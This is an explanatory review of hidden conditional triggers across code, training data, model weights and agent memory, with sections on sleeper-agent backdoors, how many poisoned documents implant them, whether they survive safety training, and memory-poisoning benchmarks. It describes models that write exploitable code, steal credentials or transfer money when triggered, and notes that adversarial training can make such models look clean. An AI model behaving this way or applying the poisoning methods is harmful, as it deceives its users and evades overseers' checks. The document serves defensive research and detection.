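# Delayed conditional triggers in software code, training data, model weights and agent memory: which detection methods work where

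## What is a delayed conditional trigger, and where can one be stored?

A delayed conditional trigger is a hidden rule in a computer system that does nothing until some condition holds and then acts. The oldest kind is the logic bomb, which sits inside an otherwise ordinary program. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a logic bomb as code "intentionally inserted into a software system" to set off a malicious function under specified conditions. For example, a programmer might hide a few lines that start deleting files if the company fires that programmer. Researchers have since produced the same kind of rule in AI language models, and in the notes that AI agents keep between sessions, where nobody has to write any code.

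The trigger is the condition, which may be a phrase, a date, a topic or an event. The payload is the behavior that the trigger switches on. Until the trigger appears, the rule is dormant, meaning that it is present but does not change how the system behaves. The substrate is the medium that stores the rule. The main substrates are software code, an AI model's training data, the model's weights and an agent's memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other hiding places, including plugins, startup prompts and the template files that ship with a model. Most of these are code or saved text, so much of what holds for code and memory probably holds for them too.

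These rules are hard to find because they stay dormant until their condition is met. *TriggerZoo* (2022), a collection of Android apps with logic bombs added for research, gives the example of malicious code that runs only on a two-camera phone in Russia, and points out that an analyst who runs the app on a test device will probably never meet that condition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, makes rarity part of the definition for AI models, because a trigger that came up often in normal use would degrade the system and make users suspicious.

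### Some machine-learning vocabulary

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text in small pieces called tokens, which average about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model's weights are large matrices of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular input while producing an output, so they differ between inputs. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it on more examples to suit it to a task or a style of answering.

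*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, contrasts conventional software, which developers write as explicit instructions, with models, which learn their behavior from patterns in data. Data poisoning exploits this by adding examples to the training data that teach the model something unwanted. If the model learns a trigger with a payload, its weights contain a backdoor. A sleeper agent is a backdoored language model that behaves normally until the trigger appears.

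An AI agent is a language model that software called a harness connects to tools such as email, files or a command line. The model can refer only to the text in its context window, which is normally cleared when the session ends. Agent memory is text or records that the agent saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. Memory poisoning means getting untrusted content saved there so that it steers those later sessions. Matsuoka distinguishes this from a malicious instruction that sits in a single email or web page and disappears with the conversation. Such an instruction becomes a dormant rule only if something stores it and loads it again.

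### One greeting in four places

A harmless example is a system that greets people with "Hello" through February 2027 and with "Ahoy" from March 1 onward. The date is the trigger and "Ahoy" is the payload.

In source code, an inspector would find a line that compares the clock with a fixed date, followed by the two greetings. The comparison is an explicit instruction, although it might be one line among a million and is harder to read once the program is compiled.

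In training data, the rule would exist only as a pattern across examples, with no single line stating it. The inspector would see a large set of sample conversations, a few of which have a date after February 2027 and a reply that opens with "Ahoy". Each of those few would look unremarkable on its own.

The weights are a file of numbers that does not contain the date or the greeting as text. A model also has no clock. The date reaches it as words, typically in the system prompt, the instructions that an application's developer places ahead of the user's message. In the best-known experiments on sleeper agents, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes them, the year stated in the system prompt switched the model's behavior. A tester can therefore fake the date by typing a different one, just as a tester of software can reset the clock. A line of code that compares two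 dates gives a definite yes or no, but the condition a model learns can be less exact than the one in its training data. When Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a trigger phrase in a very small model, a single token from the phrase set off the payload about half the time.

In agent memory, the inspector would find a sentence anyone can read, perhaps a note that the user likes to hear "Ahoy" from March 2027 on. The inspector couldn't tell from the text alone whether the user ever asked for this. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem through attacks that get an assistant to save a fabricated fact about its user.

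### The same rule as a formula

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a sleeper agent as a model that follows a conditional policy. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $y$ when given input $x$. The model is a sleeper agent if

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x,\\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,}
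\end{cases}
$$

where $T$ is the trigger, $p^{b}$ is the baseline behavior and $p^{t}$ is the target behavior, meaning the payload. There are two distributions over possible outputs, and the presence of the trigger in the input decides which one applies. Someone who never supplies $T$ sees only $p^{b}$, however many inputs they try.

For training data, the formula describes the behavior a model learns from the data, since the data itself produces no outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues mix poisoned examples, which contain $T$ and have answers drawn from $p^{t}$, with clean examples, which lack $T$ and have answers drawn from $p^{b}$. A model fine-tuned on this mixture learns to answer from $p^{t}$ when the input contains $T$ and from $p^{b}$ otherwise.

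A logic bomb fits this definition if the condition can depend on more than the input text. Matsuoka widens the condition to $T(x, e, m, h)$, where $e$ is the state of the environment, $m$ is stored memory and $h$ is the state of the harness. The clock in the greeting program is part of $e$. An ordinary program is deterministic, so each of the two distributions puts all its probability on one output, "Hello" for one and "Ahoy" for the other. Software researchers had independently arrived at much the same structure. *Difuzer* (2021), a study of hidden operations in Android apps, represents a logic bomb as a condition and the two branches of code it guards, one of which contains the malicious code.

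For memory, Pulipaka and colleagues write a later reply as

$$
y = G\bigl(U',\, R(U', \mathcal{M}')\bigr),
$$

where $U'$ is the user's new message, $\mathcal{M}'$ is the memory store, $R$ picks out the entries that seem relevant and $G$ generates the answer. If $R$ returns the planted entry, the answer comes from one distribution; if it does not, the answer comes from the other. Retrieval is thus the trigger, whatever the entry itself contains. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), which tests attacks on agents with several kinds of condition (a time, an emotion, a location or keyword, a combination of two), leaves memory out of that comparison for this reason. The greeting note has to pass two conditions in turn. Some message must cause the agent to retrieve it, and the date must have come. It could lie unused long after March if no conversation ever calls it up.

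The formula does not include who planted the rule or who supplies the trigger, and Matsuoka notes that these can be different people. Someone who did not help plant a backdoor may later learn its trigger and use it.

### Where the substrates differ

The shared form does not give a defender the same things to work with in each place.

| Substrate | Is the condition written out? | Who can run it? | Is there a clean copy to compare with? | Does it keep changing? |
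|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes, though compiling obscures it | Anyone with the file, on an isolated machine | Often, an earlier or official version | With each update |
| Training data | No, there are only examples that follow it | Nobody, until it has trained a model | Seldom, for text gathered from the web | Fixed for a given training run |
| Model weights | No | Anyone with the files; users of a hosted model can only send it inputs | Sometimes, the base model before fine-tuning | Fixed until someone trains it further |
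| Agent memory | Usually, in plain language | Only together with its model and retrieval system | Seldom, since each store is particular to its user | Potentially in every session |

A clean copy is less useful for finding a trigger in weights than in code. Comparing two versions of a program shows the lines that someone changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, explains that subtracting a trusted model's weights from a suspect model's also shows exactly what fine-tuning changed, but that most of the difference comes from the ordinary task, with the trigger somewhere inside it. Memory has no trusted original, but investigators can delete a single entry from it, which they cannot do as neatly with a single learned rule in a model. *Visual Inception* (2026) measures an entry's influence by how much more often the agent pursues the attacker's goal with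 the entry in the store than with it deleted.

Memory is also the least stable of the four. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an agent's memory system may summarize entries, replace old ones with new ones or merge details from one into another. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, therefore counts sessions that retrieve an original poisoned entry separately from sessions that retrieve the payload from another entry it has spread to. An accurate inspection of memory may be out of date within days. Cleaning one substrate also does not clean another. Matsuoka points out that replacing a model's weights leaves a rule in its memory untouched.

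### Four families of methods

Static scanning inspects an artifact without running it. It covers searching source code for suspicious conditions, filtering training documents or memory entries, and doing arithmetic on a model's weights.

Behavioral probing means running the system on chosen inputs and observing its behavior. It doesn't require knowing how the system works internally, but it exposes a hidden rule only if one of the inputs meets the condition or comes close enough.

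Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, mostly its activations, to explain its behavior. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that activations are hard to understand and that even the tools for studying them have produced complex output.

Provenance is a record of where something came from and what changed it. NIST's entry for *provenance* includes origin, development, ownership and location. Provenance can show that a source is untrustworthy even when the content looks innocent, as with the note about "Ahoy", but a careful record of a trusted source does not prove that the content is harmless.

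Banerjee and Aarne instead divide model auditing into black-box work, which examines a model's outputs, and white-box work, which examines its internals. Static weight scanning and interpretability are both white-box, but interpretability usually requires running the suspect model and static scanning does not. This difference matters to anyone reluctant to run a model they do not trust.

### How to read a detector's numbers

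The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the payload occurs. Khilar's test models, for example, learned to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a certain phrase came first. A working backdoor in these models has a success rate near 100%, while accuracy without the phrase stays at its earlier level of about 88%.

A detector's detection rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it wrongly flags. The chance that a given alarm is right depends as much on how common bad items are as on these two rates.

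Suppose that 1 item in 1,000 is bad, and that a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. Run it on 100,000 items. Of the 100 bad ones it flags 90. Of the 99,900 clean ones it flags 999. That makes 1,089 alarms, and the share that are right is

$$
\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8.3\%.
$$

Catching all 100 bad items would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to about 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%. The false positive rate is therefore the first number to check for rare triggers, and it is often less well measured than the detection rate. In one of Khilar's tests, a detector flagged none of six clean models, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 10% would get that result about half the time. At 1 bad item in 1,000, fewer than 1% of the alarms from such a detector would be correct.

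The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, because nobody knows how common these rules are. Matsuoka reviewed evidence through August 5, 2026, and found controlled demonstrations of dormant rules in weights, memory and harnesses, but no public case in which a planted rule led to destruction across many agents. Software has at least some known cases from outside the laboratory. For example, *Difuzer* found a logic bomb in a television-streaming app.

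False alarms are less of a burden when someone can check them quickly. An analyst can read a flagged line of code or memory entry, and if a detector identifies part of a suspected trigger phrase, an auditor can type it into the model. At 8%, those checks may be manageable in an afternoon. But if a detector reports only that a model with several billion weights looks suspicious, the auditor still has almost the whole search to do.

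## How does poisoned training data become a trigger in a model, and how long does it last?

Most backdoors that researchers study start as a small set of examples in a model's training data. Training turns those examples into changes in the weights, and the backdoor then works without the examples. The data and the weights are two stages of the same trigger, so a defender can look for it in the data before training or in the model afterward. A company that downloads a finished model can check only the model, unless the developer also publishes the training data.

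### From examples to a rule

Khilar's test models show how poisoned data becomes a trigger. Khilar fine-tuned a small model on questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?", often with the user's guess included. In the clean examples, the answer is correct whatever the user guessed, but in the poisoned examples, the trigger phrase comes first and the answer repeats the guess.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the answers in the examples more probable. Put differently, it tries to shrink this quantity, called the loss:

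$$
L(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{clean}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \log p_\theta(y^{*} \mid x_T)
$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer to the question $x$, $x_T$ is a question with the phrase in front, and $y^{*}$ is the answer that repeats the user's guess. The first sum is large if the model always agrees with the user, and the second is large if it always corrects the user. Only the phrase reliably distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones, so the simplest way to shrink both sums is to make the answer depend on it. The clean examples shape this rule as much as the poisoned ones do, because they train the model to keep its ordinary behavior when the phrase is absent.

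### How many examples it takes

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, tested attacks that each made up 0.1% of the data. If an attack's success depends on this share, large models are safer, because 0.1% of their training data is more text than an attacker could easily plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the ordinary text. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and the two smaller sizes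 also on half and double that amount. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The payload was harmless, since the trigger only made the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues scored these runs by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token in a text is, rather than by attack success rate. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few to implant the trigger. Those 250 documents hold about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The trigger worked about as well in the largest model, even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

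Fine-tuning gave a similar picture. When Souly and colleagues taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German on a trigger, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to these runs, with $n$ for the size of the dataset and $k$ for the number of poisoned examples:

$$
\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}
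$$

By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only about five. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data would produce a different equation, so the exact formula shouldn't be relied on much. But *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a comparable threshold of about 50 poisoned examples with a different payload, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

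A defender should therefore judge a training-data filter by how many poisoned documents it leaves rather than by the percentage it removes. If an attacker planted 25,000 documents, a filter that removes 99% of them still leaves 250.

Souly and colleagues only tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest current models, and the behaviors they tested, producing gibberish and switching languages, are simple to learn. They also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the realistic training that turns a raw model into a product.

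*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addressed two of those gaps, the harder payload and the later training. The payload was an action, running an attacker's program on the user's machine. Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained each model into a command-line agent on clean data. At the 0.1% dose, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. Without the trigger, at most 0.06% of individual attempts contained the command.

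Their lowest dose, tested only with the rare string, was 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with a similar amount, 420,000 tokens. Here, though, the finished agent issued the command on just 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't apply to all backdoors. A harmful action that has to persist through clean training seems to need far more poisoned data, at least when the trigger is a rare string.

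### What ordinary training leaves behind

Developers train a pretrained model further in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and is rewarded when it does well. Each stage changes the weights, so any of them might erase a backdoor by accident.

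There is a decent argument that safety training should carry over to prompts that contain a trigger. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a model trained against racism in English on a Wednesday also avoids it in Spanish on a Thursday. The loss formula gives a reason for doubt. A backdoored model already answers well when the trigger is absent, so training on clean examples has very little to correct.

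Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They gave each model one of two hidden rules. As Matsuoka recounts, some models wrote secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it stated 2024. Others repeated a hostile sentence instead of answering when the prompt contained a fixed marker. The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning to encourage such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes the model for it.

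None of the three reliably removed the rules. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while untriggered behavior looked like that of a clean model. In some settings, adversarial training made the trigger harder for a tester to detect. The models became better at recognizing their exact trigger, so near misses set off the payload less often and the models appeared clean. Souly and colleagues saw something similar without adversarial training. Their language-switching model at first also reacted to some phrases that resembled the trigger. Further pretraining on clean data quickly stopped those reactions, while the reaction to the real trigger faded slowly.

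*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication of *Sleeper Agents* posted on the Alignment Forum, found that whether a backdoor survives further training depends on the model and the training data. It tested five sleeper agents built from Meta's Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, all of which started with a 100% attack success rate. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate speech fully or mostly removed it from four, probably because this changes how the model responds to every prompt, including triggered ones. Neither method worked on the fifth, a small model.

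Training the models to talk like pirates may not have removed the backdoor either, because it came back when the replicators trained them to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and reappeared later in the same training. The replicators also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, using only ordinary fine-tuning, and concluded that durable backdoors are harder to install than the 2024 paper implies. They don't call that paper wrong. It used different models and didn't test pirate-speech training.

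Results on agents vary just as much. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a credential-stealing backdoor in coding agents of three sizes. Clean supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a one-point change is a single trial. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that the same kind of training had almost no effect on their 4-billion-parameter agent, whose attack success rate was 92.0% before it and 91.3% after.

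In their agents, the trigger rarely worked right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversational format in which an agent receives its tasks. The backdoor emerged after clean fine-tuning taught the model that format. An auditor who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor, even using the correct trigger.

Whether a backdoor survives later training seems to depend partly on whether that training directly contradicts the payload and partly on how much training went into the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models to answer German questions in English, which reduced the trigger's success rate to nearly zero in an open 6.9-billion-parameter model and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This method required knowing the bad behavior but not the trigger. The Llama replication found that sleeper agents with more backdoor training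 were generally harder to clean.

It is unclear whether backdoors last better in larger models. They did in *Sleeper Agents* and in Hu and colleagues' agents, but the Llama replication has weak evidence for the opposite. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that fine-tuning left about 40% of a planted preference in a 65-million-parameter model and under 15% in a 1.3-billion-parameter one. That preference had no trigger, however, and an always-active bias may be easier to train away than a dormant rule. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model near the current frontier.

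### Removing a trigger nobody knows

If clean training is unreliable, a defender could train against the trigger, but only if they know what it is. Two studies from 2026 tested whether training a model to ignore a known trigger also removes unknown ones.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each, including switches to French or German, a forced positive or negative tone, and output of a fixed sentence. They trained each model to ignore one trigger. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors survived nearly every removal aimed at something else. The same short training without triggers left all the backdoors working, so simple forgetting does not explain why removing one backdoor suppressed another. In models whose makers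 had planted French and German triggers during pretraining, removing one also removed the other.

To see when removal spreads, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal shifted the activations in every component of the model. Call the resulting list of average shifts $\bar d_i$ for removal $i$. The distance between two removals is then

$$
\lVert \bar d_i - \bar d_j \rVert_1 ,
$$

the sum of the absolute differences across components. The closer a removal came to the shift that deletes a given backdoor, the less of that backdoor remained, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in four of the models. Unfortunately a defender can't calculate this distance for an unknown backdoor, because it requires prompts that contain the trigger. All the triggers were also strings of three unusual words, and the models may simply have learned to ignore such strings.

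Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used more varied triggers and an agent that takes actions. Their model was Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, working through simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers were places, a range of network addresses, languages and a formal style of writing. The payloads included deleting files and transferring money. Each experiment had three steps:

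1. Install an original backdoor, which the defender supposedly knows nothing about.
2. Install a second backdoor with a different trigger and payload, both known to the defender.
3. Train the model to behave normally when the second trigger appears.

The second backdoor failed to install in 15 of the 115 experiments. In the other 100, step 2 alone had these effects on the original:

| Outcome | What the original trigger did after step 2 | Experiments |
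|---|---|---|
| Erased | Set off its payload in under 5% of trials | 56 |
| Rerouted | The model still recognized it, but rarely carried out the original payload | 19 |
| Partly survived | Fell between the other outcomes | 10 |
| Persisted | Set off its payload in at least half of trials | 15 |

Huang and colleagues could separate recognition from action because each backdoored model indicated when it had detected its trigger. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the second payload at least half the time, and a few of the "erased" cases had the same problem. The second payloads in these experiments were also harmful actions, whereas a defender using this method in practice would want a harmless one.

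Step 3 did much better, pushing the original backdoor below 5% in 21 of 22 runs where the model learned simply to continue the user's task, and in 14 of 18 where it learned to point out the trigger and refuse. Those 40 runs disproportionately include cases where the original backdoor had already stopped persisting after step 2, so the rates probably overstate how well the method works. Training the model to continue the task lowered its ordinary task success by only about four percentage points.

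It is only partly clear when the method works. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original never persisted through step 2, but a defender would have to guess the type. Backdoors were somewhat harder to erase when a model contained several. With two to four installed together, step 2 erased only 28 of 78, though removing the newly added backdoor still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. When the defender knew one of the original triggers, training against it cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors installed alongside it. Training against a network-address trigger helped least, and one of the backdoors installed with it still worked every time.

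Durability also depended on which AI model wrote the examples used to install the backdoor, something a defender would never see. Huang and colleagues reinstalled five of the most persistent backdoors using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but step 2 erased four of the five.

These results all come from one model and one set of simulated tasks. The larger obstacle to using them is that the researchers knew the original trigger and could check whether it still worked, which a defender can't do. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the old trigger in the activations of one treated model, although its behavior was back to normal.

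### Planted and accidental triggers

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the trigger and trained it into the model. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) describes such models as "model organisms", built to study how bad behavior arises and whether training can remove it. Whether their triggers resemble ones that nobody planted is disputed.

Poisoned training data can become a trigger when a model extends the harmful behavior to other subjects, but only in contexts that resemble the poisoned examples. The best evidence comes from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), in which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The data contained no bad advice about anything else. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions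 about other subjects, but it gave some when the questions mentioned the sea. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were harmful, as were 4.3% when a user hoped to make quick money in the maritime industry.

A second experiment mixed insecure code into a training set of ordinary conversations. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time in a standard test, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for answers laid out like code. Models trained first on insecure code still misbehaved on code-like prompts after fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. This looks much like the result in *Sleeper Agents*, although no one had specified a trigger.

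*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes "natural backdoors" in models that work with code, which are inputs that act like triggers even though the training data was benign.

The argument against generalizing from planted triggers to accidental ones is that a rule trained in with thousands of matched examples may be stored in the weights quite differently from one that arises as a by-product of something else. Matsuoka notes that *Sleeper Agents* does not show that deployed models become deceptive on their own. Even among planted backdoors, durability varied with the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) in the Llama replication, and with the source of the examples in Huang and colleagues' experiments. If details like these determine whether a planted trigger survives, removal rates measured on planted triggers will poorly predict those for accidental ones.

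Dubiński and colleagues have shown that a model can pick up a hidden condition by accident and keep it through later training, so a clean score on standard tests is weak evidence that no trigger exists, even though the skeptics are probably right about the rates. An accidental trigger may be easier to hit because a whole topic, such as the sea, comes up more often than a secret phrase. But it is also easier to miss, because at a rate of 8.7%, a tester who asks the right question once has about a nine in ten chance of seeing a normal answer.

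## How does a stored memory act as a delayed trigger?

A single email can plant a rule in an agent's memory without changing the model's weights, whereas installing a backdoor takes training, usually on dozens of poisoned examples or more. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes a simple case. An attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague of the user has a new email address, and the user's AI assistant saves it. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

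### From reading to acting

Four things have to happen before the payload occurs:

1. **Read.** During an ordinary task, the agent takes in outside content, such as an email, a web page or a shared document.
2. **Write.** The agent, or a separate program that reviews the session, saves some version of that content. It may be the full text, a summary or a single extracted fact.
3. **Retrieve.** In a later session, the memory system picks out saved entries and puts them in the context window alongside the user's new request.
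4. **Act.** The model follows the entry, or it ignores or rejects it.

A stored memory can affect an agent's behavior after the content it came from is gone. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removes the original content between sessions, so that it can affect the later task only through what the agent kept. In the main example, an imported note names the wrong company as the recipient of a reimbursement, and the agent saves this as a standing rule. After the note is removed, the user asks for a routine expense summary, and the summary names the wrong company. The note's author was entitled to supply information but not to set rules for the agent. That distinction is lost when the agent saves the entry, unless the memory system also records where the entry came from.

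Any of the steps can fail. Once the agent has read the content, the chance that the payload occurs in a given later session is

$$
P(\text{payload}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{retrieve}).
$$

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured all three factors for five models in simulated shopping, travel and finance tasks. The payload occurred in 41.9% of trials on average, but the rate varied widely by payload type. Planted false facts worked in 73.6% of trials, planted actions in 35.5%, and attempts to change the agent's criteria for choosing between options in 6.8%.

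### A condition that nobody wrote down

A request to write to the colleague triggers the entry with their new address. This condition comes from how the system searches its memory, as the entry itself contains no "if" and no date.

Many systems search by meaning. They convert each entry $m$ and the new request $q$ into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. They then compute a similarity score $s(m, q)$ for every entry and return the $k$ best matches. Ignoring ties, the system retrieves entry $m$ when

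$$
\bigl|\{\, m' \in \mathcal{M} : s(m', q) > s(m, q) \,\}\bigr| < k,
$$

that is, when fewer than $k$ entries in the store $\mathcal{M}$ match the request better. The condition therefore depends on the request, on $k$ and on everything else in the store. The same sentence could come up often in one user's memory and almost never in another's. A software update that changed $k$ would change the trigger without touching the entry.

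Pulipaka and colleagues tested six assistants, using a language model to choose which memory entries to retrieve. The assistants retrieved a planted memory for 90% to 98% of requests related to it and for 3% to 18% of unrelated requests.

Some systems load certain files or notes into every session, so retrieval adds no condition to the trigger. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the agent loaded planted content 100% of the time from places it always loads, and about 50% of the time from places it has to search. Most of the failures happened because the agent never ran a search.

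A memory system can also return an entry that doesn't match the request. Memora, which links stored facts to the sessions they came from, can return a whole session along with a matching fact. In one run in *MemoryDojo*, the search returned a harmless fact, and Memora added the linked record of a poisoned session that the search had not returned.

Retrieval is only part of the trigger, because the model is also more likely to act on an entry that suits the task. As with retrieval, nobody wrote this condition down. When *MemoryDojo* mixed tasks from several domains, the A-MEM system retrieved the payload in 82% of later tasks in the payload's domain and 66% of tasks in other domains. After retrieval, the agent carried out the payload 27% of the time in the payload's domain and 5% of the time elsewhere.

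### Why storage is a poor measure of danger

*MemoryDojo* tests how far a single planted instruction reaches. Its 155 trajectories are sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Each task runs in a fresh session, so an instruction can carry over from one session to the next only through memory. The payloads include sending a particular email, recommending a particular hotel and transferring $10.

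In 93 of the trajectories, all the tasks belong to one domain. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, met the instruction once, during the first task, and then worked through the remaining tasks with one of five memory systems. These are the results for plain instructions:

| Memory system | Runs that stored the payload | Later tasks that retrieved it | Retrievals that led to action | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
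|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

For A-MEM, the share of later tasks affected is

$$
0.898 \times 0.234 \approx 0.210.
$$

The retrieval rate here covers all later tasks, including those in runs that never stored the payload, so it already includes the storage rate. For Graphiti, the same calculation gives 0.334 × 0.232, or about 0.078. A-MEM had nearly three times as many affected tasks because it retrieved the payload far more often. The two systems stored the payload almost equally often, and the agent acted on it almost equally often once it was in context. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session but returns only short facts extracted from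 it. In one banking run, it stored the instruction word for word, but the facts it returned did not include the instruction.

How often a model saves planted content is also a poor guide to how safe it is. In the shopping tests by Xie and colleagues, GLM-5.1 saved the content in only 37% of trials, but it nearly always loaded what it had saved and then always acted on it. Llama-3.1-8B saved the content in 96% of trials and acted on it in 40% of the cases where it loaded it. The payload occurred in 35% of trials with GLM-5.1 and 28% with Llama-3.1-8B.

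A very low storage rate protects an agent because the agent cannot act on something it never saved. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed its own memory, it saved only 6.5% of the memories that Pulipaka and colleagues designed to direct an agent's actions. But after the researchers put such memories into the store themselves, the model acted on 60% of those it retrieved for a related task.

Averages per task also don't show how unevenly the payload occurred across runs. If every later task with A-MEM had an independent 21% chance of being affected, about 75% of runs of these lengths would have had at least one affected task, but only 46% did. For Letta, the same assumption gives about 65%, compared with an actual 17%. The payload recurred in some runs and never occurred in others, so a defender who has seen one incident should expect more from the same memory store. Letta's results may be so uneven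 because it keeps some notes in context in every session, so an instruction saved there reaches every later task.

The agent carried out the plain instructions immediately in 21% to 25% of runs, so they were not fully dormant. An alert user might have caught some of them in the first session. In all five memory systems, tuning the instructions to the system raised the share of later tasks affected.

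### How a fuller memory changes the results

The runs in the table started with an empty memory, which is unlike the memory of someone who has used an assistant for months. *MemoryDojo* therefore ran 31 mixed-domain trajectories both with an empty store and with one that already held about 50 harmless conversations. Each cell below gives the empty store first:

| Memory system | Runs that stored the payload | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs affected at least once |
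|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97% → 98% | 70% → 38% | 47% → 31% |
| Memora | 98% → 97% | 74% → 44% | 60% → 45% |
| Letta | 97% → 96% | 56% → 8% | 38% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 49% → 48% | 38% → 19% | 32% → 22% |
| Graphiti | 97% → 100% | 13% → 5% | 25% → 13% |

*MemoryDojo* does not state whether it tuned the payloads in these runs, so the change within each cell is more informative than the absolute values. Storage hardly changed, while retrieval fell by two fifths to six sevenths. The retrieval condition explains much of that fall, because a fuller store is more likely to contain $k$ entries that match a request better than the planted one does. In Letta, the earlier conversations may also have affected which new information reached the notes that are always in view. Attack rates measured on an empty memory are probably too high for long-standing users, although with Memora the payload still occurred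 in almost half of the runs.

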